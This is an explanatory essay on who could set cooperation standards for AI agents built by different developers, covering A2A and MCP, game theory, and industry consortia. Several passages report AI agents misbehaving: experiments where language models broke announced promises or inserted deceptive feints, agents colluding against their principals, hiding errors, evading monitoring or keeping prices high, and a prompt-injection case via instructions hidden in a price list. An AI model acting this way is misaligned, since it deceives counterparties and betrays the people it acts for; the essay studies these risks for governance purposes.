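# Who could set cooperation standards for AI agents from different developers

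## AI agents from different developers and the standards they might share

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, acting on someone's behalf through software tools or messages. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and negotiate prices, and some of these agents have begun to deal with agents from other companies. No body has the authority to say how they should behave toward one another or which commitments they must keep. Candidates for the role include associations of AI companies, the open engineering communities that maintain the internet's protocols, international standards organisations, national governments, and firms that bind one another by contract. Which of them is suitable depends a good deal on the kind of rule, since setting a message format requires different powers from prohibiting deception.

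### Agents and the parties behind them

Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, with software that turns the model's output into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how these agents work in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, perhaps by searching the web or making a payment, and the result goes back to the model as input. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such cycle, and they do not count it as an agent.

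Every agent has a developer, a deployer and a principal. The developer is the company or group that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the business that runs the agent, usually with its own instructions and data. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. One company can fill all three roles, but different parties often fill them. For example, a traveller may book a flight through an agent that a travel agency runs on a model from an AI company.

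The term "principal" comes from law and economics, where it means someone who has another party, the agent, act for them. Kolt (2026) applies this work to AI agents and finds the same problems. The agent may have information that the principal lacks, it has discretion, and its loyalty is uncertain. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but Kolt doubts that they will work well on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. When two agents interact, each principal also depends on the conduct of the other principal's agent, which owes it no loyalty.

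### A buyer's agent and a seller's agent

Suppose a chain of cafés needs coffee every month and a roaster wants to supply it. Each uses an AI agent, and the two agents run on models from different developers. The agents exchange messages about quantity, price, delivery dates and what the roaster owes if a delivery is late. Neither agent can see the other's instructions, so the chain's highest acceptable price and the roaster's lowest stay private. Once they agree, the roaster sets stock aside and the chain stops looking for other suppliers, so each side loses if the other backs out.

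The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues point to Pactum, a company whose agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The firms they consulted in mid-2026 indicated that hardly anyone was deliberately connecting agents to one another, even within a single organisation. They also caution that words such as "negotiate" describe a pattern in agents' outputs and don't imply human-like understanding or intent. The same caution applies to an agent's "promise".

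Agents from different developers must first understand each other's messages. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a record that reads "coffee, 03-07-2026, quantity 18". To the buyer, this means 18 bags on 7 March, but to the supplier it means 18 crates on 3 July. No software error occurs, and neither firm notices the problem until the coffee fails to arrive. Two formats now help agents exchange information. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets separate agents describe themselves and exchange tasks. These formats can carry the order from one firm to the other, but the firms must also agree on a vocabulary that specifies whether "18" means bags or crates.

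The roaster also has to know whom it is dealing with. An agent may falsely claim to act for the café chain, or its authority may have lapsed. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises days into the negotiation that the figure should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit in the company's own system. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller had no way to see the change. Agent identities are also easy to create. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A dishonest supplier could use many agents to write its own references.

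A known party can send clear messages and still break its word. The roaster's agent might claim stock that does not exist, or behave well for months and then default on the largest order. Human traders do this too, but an agent may also fail to honor a commitment its principal made sincerely. The roaster may have promised fair dealing in good faith, but what its agent does depends on how the model interprets its instructions when it acts. The threat of dismissal, ordinarily used against employees, does not work on software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems and information asymmetries among seven factors that can underlie miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents.

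Broken promises have partial remedies. A smart contract, a program that releases a payment when set conditions hold, can carry out some promises without relying on the agents to keep them. A cancellation period gives people time to catch a bad deal, and a public record lets future customers check an agent's past conduct. However, the record is useless if an agent with a bad history can return under a new name. Enforcing promises therefore depends on identifying agents, which in turn depends on messages that both sides can read.

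An interoperability format is a shared rule for how agents find, identify and send messages to one another. A behavioural commitment is a promise about what an agent will or will not do toward other agents, such as keeping an agreement or refusing to deceive. A cooperation standard is a published rule on either or both, meant for agents from more than one developer. Identity is only partly a matter of format. A format can set the layout of a digital credential, but somebody with authority over other people's agents must also decide who may issue credentials and when to withdraw them.

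### What a standard is and how it comes to bind

A standard is a published rule for common and repeated use. For example, ISO 8601 is an international standard for writing dates, under which 3 July 2026 becomes 2026-07-03. If both coffee firms had followed it, they would at least have agreed on the day. Following the standard is voluntary, whereas a law applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it, and the state enforces it.

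Voluntary standards can still become very hard to refuse. Sometimes adoption alone is enough. If most buyers' agents use one message format, a seller whose agent cannot read it loses customers, even though no one has ordered the seller to use it. A contract can make the same format an obligation, as when an online marketplace requires it for entry and expels sellers who ignore it. A government or a large company can announce that it will buy only from suppliers who comply, so anyone who wants the sale must follow the standard. Finally, a legislature can write a standard into a statute, or provide that a firm that follows it will count as having met the law's requirements.

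Voluntary adoption works much better for common formats than for commitments about behaviour. Each firm that adopts a common format benefits from it and makes it more useful to the others. Promises of restraint lack this incentive, because a firm whose agent keeps one can lose out to firms whose agents do not. Reid and colleagues make this point about shared resources such as water or network capacity, where if one organisation configures its agents to hold back, others soon take what it left. They conclude that voluntary restraint does not solve the problem and that a common framework has to enforce the limits. Among other evidence, they cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a renewable resource even though a sustainable strategy was available. Supply contracts differ from simulated fisheries because reputation and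 the hope of repeat business also matter. The incentive is still similar, which gives reason to expect that promises about behaviour will need to be backed by contract, procurement or statute, and checked by someone.

The amount of that backing available depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents and can impose its rules. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared terms, either by agreement among themselves or because a marketplace sets them. The terms can define "crate", name an arbitrator and require joint testing. Open environments have no common authority, and any shared rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. If the café chain's agent finds the roaster's agent on the open web, Reid and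 colleagues advise assuming that the counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. Standards for agents from different developers can add the most in federated and open settings, where the designers may never have tested their agents together.

### Four criteria for comparing the candidates

Legitimacy here means the reasons that people affected by a rule have to accept it. They may accept it because they had a say, because the procedure was fair, or because the rule does its job. A body can be strong on one of these grounds and weak on another. For example, a small group of engineers might write an excellent delivery standard without ever speaking to a café owner. People outside the firms in the deal are also affected. If the agents of several roasters each learn that matching a rival's price rise is more profitable than undercutting it, prices can climb without the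 agents communicating. Reid and colleagues observe that in such cases the firms that deploy the agents typically gain at consumers' expense. A body that hears only from developers and deployers is badly placed to notice this kind of harmful cooperation.

The same body can be quick at one stage of setting a standard and slow at another. A single company, for example, can publish a format whenever it likes and then wait years for its rivals to adopt it. Speed therefore needs three separate measures. The time to a first text runs from the decision to write a standard until its publication. The time to adoption runs from publication until enough agents follow the standard for others to rely on it. The time to revise is how long the body takes to change a text that has proved wrong or out of date.

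Revising standards deserves more attention than it usually gets. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of similar agents, then six months later faces dozens with different strategies. A behavioural standard written for the first market may fit the second poorly. Waiting also has drawbacks, since they expect common infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than to retrofit once many agents depend on something else. A body that publishes early and revises slowly could therefore do lasting harm with a bad first draft.

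Capture occurs when some participants steer a rule-making body toward their own interests at the expense of those it should serve. For example, a large developer might secure an identity rule that only its own registry can satisfy, so that the café chain and the roaster both have to pay it for the right to trade. Influence alone is not capture. Most people who understand these systems work for the companies that make them, and a committee without them would write poor standards. The risk of capture depends on how easily such participants can use their knowledge, money or market share to secure rules that disadvantage everyone else.

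Fragmentation here means the division of agents along political lines into groups that follow incompatible standards. Reid and colleagues focus on commercial fragmentation, in which major vendors adopt different standards or implement the same one differently. A translation service or pressure from a customer can often overcome a commercial split, but if the café chain and the roaster are in rival political blocs, the law on one side may forbid the same fix. Fragmentation is also harder to score than slowness, because some division may be acceptable if it lets countries choose their own rules on conduct, though incompatible date formats are much harder to justify.

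### The gap that current work identifies

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study by Reid and colleagues from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The study makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything. It is useful here because Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act on each risk, and in several places answer that nobody is.

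Identity is their clearest case. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted issuer exists to vouch for agents. They compare this to websites before Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service that issues the certificates behind secure web connections. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might be the best convener for an agent equivalent, but none has taken on the task. Reputation records that resist fake identities would need agreement across platforms, which no single operator has the standing to secure. An emergency stop would also need such agreement, because no operator could alone halt a fault spreading through many platforms at once. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

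A second document followed within weeks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo announced on 2 September 2026, grew out of a workshop that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American policy research organisation. It sets out five areas for action:

- Identify: standard agent IDs, model registries and other infrastructure for tracing an action to whoever is accountable for it.
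- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave when they interact with other systems, including tests for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
- Monitor: continuous observation, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents.
- Report: channels for reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: liability rules, insurance and procurement standards that reward responsible behaviour.

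Others have arrived at much the same starting point. AI Frontiers published proposals for agent IDs and registration after a workshop of twenty-five participants in August 2026, and Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* argues for IDs, registries and central incident reporting by analogy with shipping. This agreement carries less weight than the number of documents suggests, because the field is small and its members read one another. Reid and colleagues draw on Hammond et al., and Hammond spoke at the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar on the memo. None of these proposals has a record of success, since the infrastructure they call for is largely unbuilt.

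The five areas also lean heavily toward finding out what agents have done and attaching consequences to it, which presupposes some agreement on what agents ought to do. An ID would let the café chain trace a false claim about stock to the roaster, and an incident report would record it, but neither settles whether a seller's agent may bluff about its stock or whether a buyer's agent may walk away when a cheaper offer turns up. Somebody has to write those rules, and the Cooperative AI Foundation treats the choice of actors as open. Its *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) lists questions for the foundation's seminar on 10 September, including which actors are best placed to carry out the five actions and how governments, industry, civil society and researchers could divide the responsibility.

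## Message formats and commitments to behave

Interoperability formats and behavioural commitments both govern what an agent does, but checking them takes different evidence. If a format specifies where the quantity goes in an order, anyone with a copy of the exchange can see whether both sides followed it. Checking a behavioural commitment, such as a rule against bluffing about stock, requires facts from outside the messages, like how much coffee a roaster has in its warehouse or what its agent does next month.

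A rule's wording does not reliably show whether it is part of a message format or a commitment to behave. The Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids programs from responding to a notification, which is a one-way message. This rule restricts conduct, but it belongs to the format because a test program can catch every breach by reading the traffic. "Never claim stock you do not have" is also a prohibition, but it is a commitment to behave, since a false claim can be correctly formatted. Another way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an agent gains by breaking the rule while everyone else keeps it.

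### One order through A2A and MCP

A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects: a card that describes an agent, a message, a task, and an artifact, which is whatever the task produces. The café chain's coffee order uses all four.

The chain's agent first fetches the roaster's Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on the roaster's website. The card lists the agent's name and skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and the login methods it supports. The chain's agent picks the first connection on the list that it can use and sends a message, which has a unique ID and carries text, files, links or structured data. An order would normally be sent as structured data, but A2A allows any structure, so "quantity 18" is valid whether the sender means bags or crates.

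The roaster's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has its own ID and a status that changes as work proceeds. If it is unclear whether the chain wants bags or crates, the agent can set the status to "input required" and wait for an answer. It can set a different status if it needs a credential or a manager's approval. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and a completed task would normally include an artifact such as an order confirmation.

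Before confirming, the roaster's agent has to check the stock, and it may use MCP to do so. It sends the firm's inventory server a request that names a tool, such as a stock lookup, and gives the product as an argument. Under the version of 28 July 2026, servers no longer keep a protocol session between requests, and each request carries all the protocol information the server needs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* illustrates this with a sample call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that has to connect several calls issues a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument.

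Suppose the lookup returns 12 bags. The chain's agent never sees this result because A2A treats agents as opaque, which means they work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools. The roaster's agent can then confirm 18 bags, and every message in both protocols will still be valid.

Backing out is just as easy to express. An A2A agent may mark a task as rejected at the start, or later if it determines that it "can't or won't proceed". The chain learns that the deal is off, but the format attaches no consequence to backing out. It may also be hard to prove what the roaster promised. A2A does not treat messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information, and the agent doing the work decides which of them go into the task's history. If the roaster's agent promised a delivery date in a message, that message could be missing from the record, which the roaster's own agent keeps.

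Both specifications include rules on conduct that the protocols cannot enforce. The Model Context Protocol has principles on user consent, privacy and the safe use of tools, but developers have to build these into their own applications. A2A requires an agent to check every caller's authorisation, but each agent sets its own rules on who may do what. Payment needs a separate protocol, and Ghumare lists further gaps in A2A, including the lack of a standard registry of agents and of shared definitions for the skills that agents list on their cards.

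### Why a published format holds and a published promise does not

Two small games show why some of these gaps are harder to fill than a missing date format. The payoffs in each table are illustrative, with the chain's listed first and the roaster's second.

| Choosing a format | Roaster uses format A | Roaster uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain uses format A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Chain uses format B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

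If both firms use the same format, whether A or B, neither gains by switching alone, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A published standard lets each firm predict which format the other will use, and both then have a reason to keep following it. Real firms may disagree about which format to adopt, since each would rather keep the one its software already uses.

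| Keeping promises | Roaster keeps its promise | Roaster breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Chain keeps its promise | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Chain breaks its promise | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the chain does better by breaking its promise, whatever the roaster does. If the roaster keeps its promise, the chain gets 4 instead of 3, and if the roaster breaks it, the chain gets 1 instead of 0. The roaster faces the same choice, so both break their promises and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping them. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and publishing a standard that reads "keep your promises" does not change what either side gets from each choice.

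Repeat business can change the incentive to cheat. Suppose each side keeps its promises until the other breaks one, and breaks every promise after that. Let *d* be the probability that another deal follows the current one. Keeping promises is worth 3 per deal, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating yields 4 now and 1 in every later deal, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Keeping promises is at least as good when *d* is one third or more. A roaster with a monthly customer easily meets that threshold, but a one-off seller does not, and neither does an agent that can cheat and return under a new name. A penalty of more than 1 for each broken promise would make keeping promises the better choice even in a single deal, provided that someone can detect the breach and collect the penalty.

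### Promises that the other side can read

Another way to change the game is to let each side read the other's decision rule before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes players who submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program takes the other's text as input and then picks an action. One such program keeps its promise if the other program's text is identical to its own, and breaks it otherwise. If the chain and the roaster both submit this program, each gets 3. If the roaster submits anything else, the chain's program breaks its promise and the roaster gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

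A standards body could publish that program, and adopting it would be much like adopting a format. If the firms match, each gets a payoff of 3, and a firm that departs alone gets 1 or less. The weakness is that the program compares text. Two programs with the same logic but different variable names would not cooperate, so every developer would have to use code that is identical down to the last character.

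Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, got around this with programs that look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs cooperate. FairBot can also cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, and as long as its proof system is sound,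 it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee for a large language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and people can tell little from them about how it will respond to a particular offer. Many commercial developers also keep the weights secret. Even if the roaster disclosed them, the chain could not be sure that the same model was running, with the same instructions and tools, when the deal came up. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that once produced an honest reply may not do so again. Program equilibrium depends on agents being able to read each other's code, whereas A2A lets them keep their inner workings hidden. This protects the chain's price ceiling, but it also hides information that might have justified trust.

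### What experiments have found

A model can avoid part of this problem by writing a short program and letting the program decide. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models understand such programs. Each model read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted which would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. An error rate of about one in eight is high for a contract. Spotting a program written to mislead is probably harder than this test, though newer models may do better at both.

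The researchers then had agents running on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play for them over ten matches. Before writing each program, an agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous match. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents put feints into their code but did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is some evidence that readable code makes deception less effective, although it comes from one model in two simple games. The agents also read code from the previous match, so an opponent could change its program for the next one.

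When agents exchange only words, their promises are weak evidence of what they will do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement, showed it the other players' announcements, and let it choose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most models gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The 56.6% figure probably overstates how often a business agent would cheat, because the models had not chosen their promises and faced no penalty for breaking them. It also counts departures that hurt nobody.

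*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a longer test in which three models played for ten rounds and recorded a private plan before each announcement. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the departures from the announcements already appeared in the private plan. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another, so a certificate earned in one kind of deal would be weak evidence about behavior in a different kind.

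Some models also treated an announcement as binding, while others treated it as cheap talk, which commits the speaker to nothing. The resulting gaps in payoff lasted through all ten rounds. A format could help by marking each message as either a binding promise or a statement of current plans. This would remove the excuse of a misunderstanding, though it would not make anyone keep a promise.

An agent can fail to keep a promise even when it has no incentive to cheat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their deployment gives them no means to do. The roaster's agent might offer to warn the chain about a delay, although nothing will restart it once the conversation ends. A2A addresses a small part of this problem by having agents declare on their cards whether they can send notifications later. *CoopEval* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares repetition, reputation,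 mediation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. A body that certifies agents would need similar tests in which several models play the same game.

### FIPA and the problem of unverifiable beliefs

An earlier generation of researchers tried to build honesty into the message format. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published a language in which every message had a type, such as "inform", "request" or "propose". FIPA defined these types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. Under the standard, an agent could send an "inform" message only if it believed the statement and wanted the receiver to believe it too. A roaster's agent that claimed to have stock it knew didn't exist would have violated this rule.

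In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, Singh (1998) objected that nobody outside an agent can verify what it believes. Any developer could claim compliance, and no test could disprove the claim. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models. Shi and colleagues could read their models' private plans because they ran the experiment, but a café chain can't read those of a roaster's agent. Written reasoning also may not reflect what drives a model's choice.

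Singh proposed defining messages by the public obligations they create. In later work along these lines, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example, the roaster owes the chain 18 bags by 3 July if the chain pays a deposit. Anyone who can see the payment and the delivery can tell whether the roaster kept its commitment, whatever its agent believed. This works less well for a general promise of honesty, such as "My agent will not mislead yours", because it specifies no payment or delivery that an outsider could look for.

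Public commitments also need rules about who may change them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in a simulated workplace chat and found that smaller models kept promises even after the person they were made to had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who told them to reinstate a promise. A rule that only the right person could release a promise corrected the undue deference, and an agent could track the state of its promises in its own ledger. In a commercial deal, the party owed a promise would also want a copy of that ledger.

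A2A avoids Singh's objection by not defining what messages mean. It has no message type for an offer or a promise. But it allows extensions, and an agent can mark an extension as required and refuse to deal with anyone who does not comply with it. Developers could use such an extension to add a commitment record without writing a new protocol.

### Identity, logs and attestation

Some rules cover both format and behaviour. A2A lets the roaster sign its Agent Card cryptographically so that the chain's software can check whether anyone has altered it. As Ghumare points out, the chain must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Rules for delegated authority are less developed. Yao and Sarker (2026), in *Problem Space Analysis of AI Agent Protocols in IETF*, found no standard way in A2A or MCP to limit an agent's authority to act on someone's behalf, set an end date for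 it or withdraw it. A buyer would need this to lower an agent's spending limit halfway through a negotiation. Their analysis was a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols. The proposal has since expired, and it predates the July version of MCP.

A message format can fix a log's layout, but the contents depend on whoever keeps the log. A company whose agent keeps the log gains if the agent leaves out a promise that it later breaks. If both agents sign each commitment and keep a copy, neither can quietly drop it. But even a complete log of one channel will not include a side deal that the agents made through another.

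Attestation is a signed statement, usually backed by a secure chip, about which software a machine is running. It could show that the roaster's agent uses the same model and instructions that an independent laboratory tested. This comes closer to program equilibrium than a promise alone does, because the chain learns something about the mechanism that will make the decision. But attestation only identifies the software. The laboratory's tests may not predict how that software will behave in a new deal, and the results on promise-keeping are a reason for caution.

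### When an agent should refuse

Agents can also cooperate against the people they act for. The roaster's agent might ask for the highest price the chain would pay, and the chain's agent might reveal it to be helpful. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar point about training models to be kind to everyone, noting that an agent negotiating a contract should not split the difference if a better deal is possible. Two agents could even agree to hide a shipping error from both firms. The failures Reid and colleagues examine include coordination that evades monitoring. Code that agents can read also makes such arrangements easier, since rival roasters' agents could use it to keep prices high.

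A standard could reasonably require an agent to refuse when the other side asks it to exceed its authority, conceal something important from its principal or help break the law. It is harder to write a rule about lawful harm to third parties. A café that places a large order for the last of the harvest hurts other cafés, but most people would call that ordinary competition. Deciding which harms to forbid means deciding whose interests count, and technical expertise doesn't give a committee any special claim to make that choice.

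An agent could also use a duty to refuse as an excuse to break a deal. If the chain's agent finds cheaper beans after agreeing to a deal, it could claim that completing the purchase would harm its principal. The standard would have to distinguish turning down a new deal from abandoning an accepted one, and allow abandonment only on narrow grounds, such as illegality or release by the creditor. A2A uses the same "rejected" status for both and does not require a reason.

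### Whether formats have to come first

There is a practical case for settling message formats before rules of behaviour, because nobody can enforce a promise without knowing who made it and what it was. A record of who made a promise, who it was made to and when it is due would be useful even before anyone agrees on penalties for breaking it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* suggests that the order is not absolute. For one week, AI agents bought and sold goods on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. They completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, and they negotiated in ordinary language without a protocol designed for the purpose. Language models can evidently infer much from context. But the traders were colleagues using their employer's messaging system, so the company could identify everyone and deal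 with complaints. Agents that meet on the open web have no shared employer to do this.

A more serious objection is that a format's omissions also shape behaviour. Because A2A lets the roaster's agent choose which messages to keep, a firm that wants a reliable record has to build one itself, and a dishonest firm can accept the default. The new version of MCP raises a similar concern. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Akamai found that server developers and platform operators must now make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. Their mistakes could let an attacker hijack a workflow or reach another customer's data. Akamai has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, but removing sessions from the protocol does leave more for each developer to get right.

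Version 1.0 of A2A changed how messages identify their contents, which broke software written for the previous version, and Ghumare notes that the JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. Developers could add a commitment record as an optional extension without breaking anything, but a firm that expects to break its promises would have little reason to adopt it. These are reasons to put the record into the core format early, while few agents from different firms deal with one another. The engineers who maintain the format could do that without deciding which promises agents must make or what happens to a firm whose agent breaks one.

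## Consortia of AI developers

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, has hosted both MCP and A2A since it took in A2A in August 2026. Almost any company can pay to join. A much smaller consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, has six members, all large AI developers, who exchange information about the dangers of their most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both and have a seat on each board. A rule these five agreed on would apply to a large share of the agents in use, even if nobody else adopted it.

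### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a launch, and promise at least three years of financial support. The Forum therefore already makes some conduct a condition of entry, but its conditions cover how a company runs its own affairs, not how its agents treat other developers' agents.

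The Frontier Model Forum's members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. Most of the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or public affairs. The report gives revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, which is enough to bring experts together but probably not to test agents at scale. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme that its founding members and several philanthropists set up. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects that included evaluating agents.

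The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces advice. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, mainly about biological and cyber threats, safety tests and developers' policies for severe risks. None of the titles concerns interactions between agents from different firms.

The Forum's one multilateral commitment is an agreement to share information, which all six members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

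- Vulnerabilities: flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
- Threats: attempts to gain access to a frontier model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example in making weapons or attacking computer systems.

Sharing is voluntary, and members may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as detecting attacks or improving tests. In a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum said members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers. It also said the exchange had improved members' models. Outsiders cannot verify this because the exchanges are confidential.

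The agreement would cover some of what could go wrong in the coffee deal. If the roaster's agent took control of the chain's agent by hiding instructions in a price list, the developer of the chain's agent could report the trick to the other members as a vulnerability, but the café chain would not hear about the report. If the roaster's agent promised 18 bags and delivered 12, the case would fit none of the three categories.

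### What the Forum has said about agents

In March 2026 the Forum answered a request for comments on agent security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The reply, Frontier Model Forum (2026), names four main concerns: harmful actions by the agent itself, leaks of sensitive data, tampering with a model's training, and unsafe configuration. It devotes one sentence to interaction between agents, in a list of areas for research and guidance, saying that this brings new risks and also opportunities for defenders. Another item mentions a lack of guidance on how multi-agent systems should interact securely. The leading developers were asking a public body to help fill this gap and did not propose a rule of their own.

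The Frontier Model Forum's longer brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), followed in June and covers how to keep an agent from being turned against its user. Among other measures, it recommends limiting the tools an agent can use and having a human confirm risky or irreversible actions. It also discusses a proposal that, for riskier uses, no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

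An agent that negotiates with a stranger normally needs all three. The chain's agent knows the highest price the chain will pay, reads messages from a roaster it has never dealt with, and has to answer them. The chain could split the work between several agents or involve a person, but the Forum acknowledges that such restrictions make agents less useful. The advice treats the other side's agent as a source of danger, which is sensible for security, but it doesn't cover what one's own agent owes the other side, so a roaster could follow the whole brief and still let its agent bluff about stock.

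### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent program called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed eight Platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

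A member's rights depend on its tier. The fees below come from the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* and apply to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Fee | Formal say |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A nominee in elections for shared Gold seats on the board |
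| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Places in working groups and nominations for committees |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Participation without a vote |

The foundation has capped the Platinum tier at eight members and closed it, so a ninth company cannot buy a guaranteed seat. The governing board controls strategy and the budget and approves new projects. It has appointed a technical committee to review projects that apply to join, also with one representative from each Platinum member. Seven working groups cover subjects such as identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that any member may join these groups, though Platinum and Gold members chair them, and that anyone may watch the technical committee's meetings. Nalley chairs the board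 and works for Amazon Web Services. The arrangement gives the members that pay the most an obvious way to gain undue influence.

The Agentic AI Foundation has grown quickly from the 49 members named in its launch announcement. It added 97 in February, for a total of 146 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and had 190 by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 247 by 13 August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). The mix of members has also changed. Twelve of the 43 who joined in May were Associates, including Consumer Reports, the US Army and the government of New South Wales, as were 21 of the 57 who joined in August. Huawei and Alibaba have joined as Gold members. This growth shows that organisations want to take part where the formats are made, but not that they are willing to accept limits on what their agents do.

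A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation four days after the August count. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the transfer, and the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) confirmed it the same day. Google launched A2A in April 2025. THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) reported that Google passed the protocol to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The latest move puts A2A and MCP under the same board, which should make it easier to settle matters that concern both, such as how an agent proves its identity. The Agentic AI Foundation promises governance that no single participant controls, but its announcement contains no rule on who approves changes to A2A.

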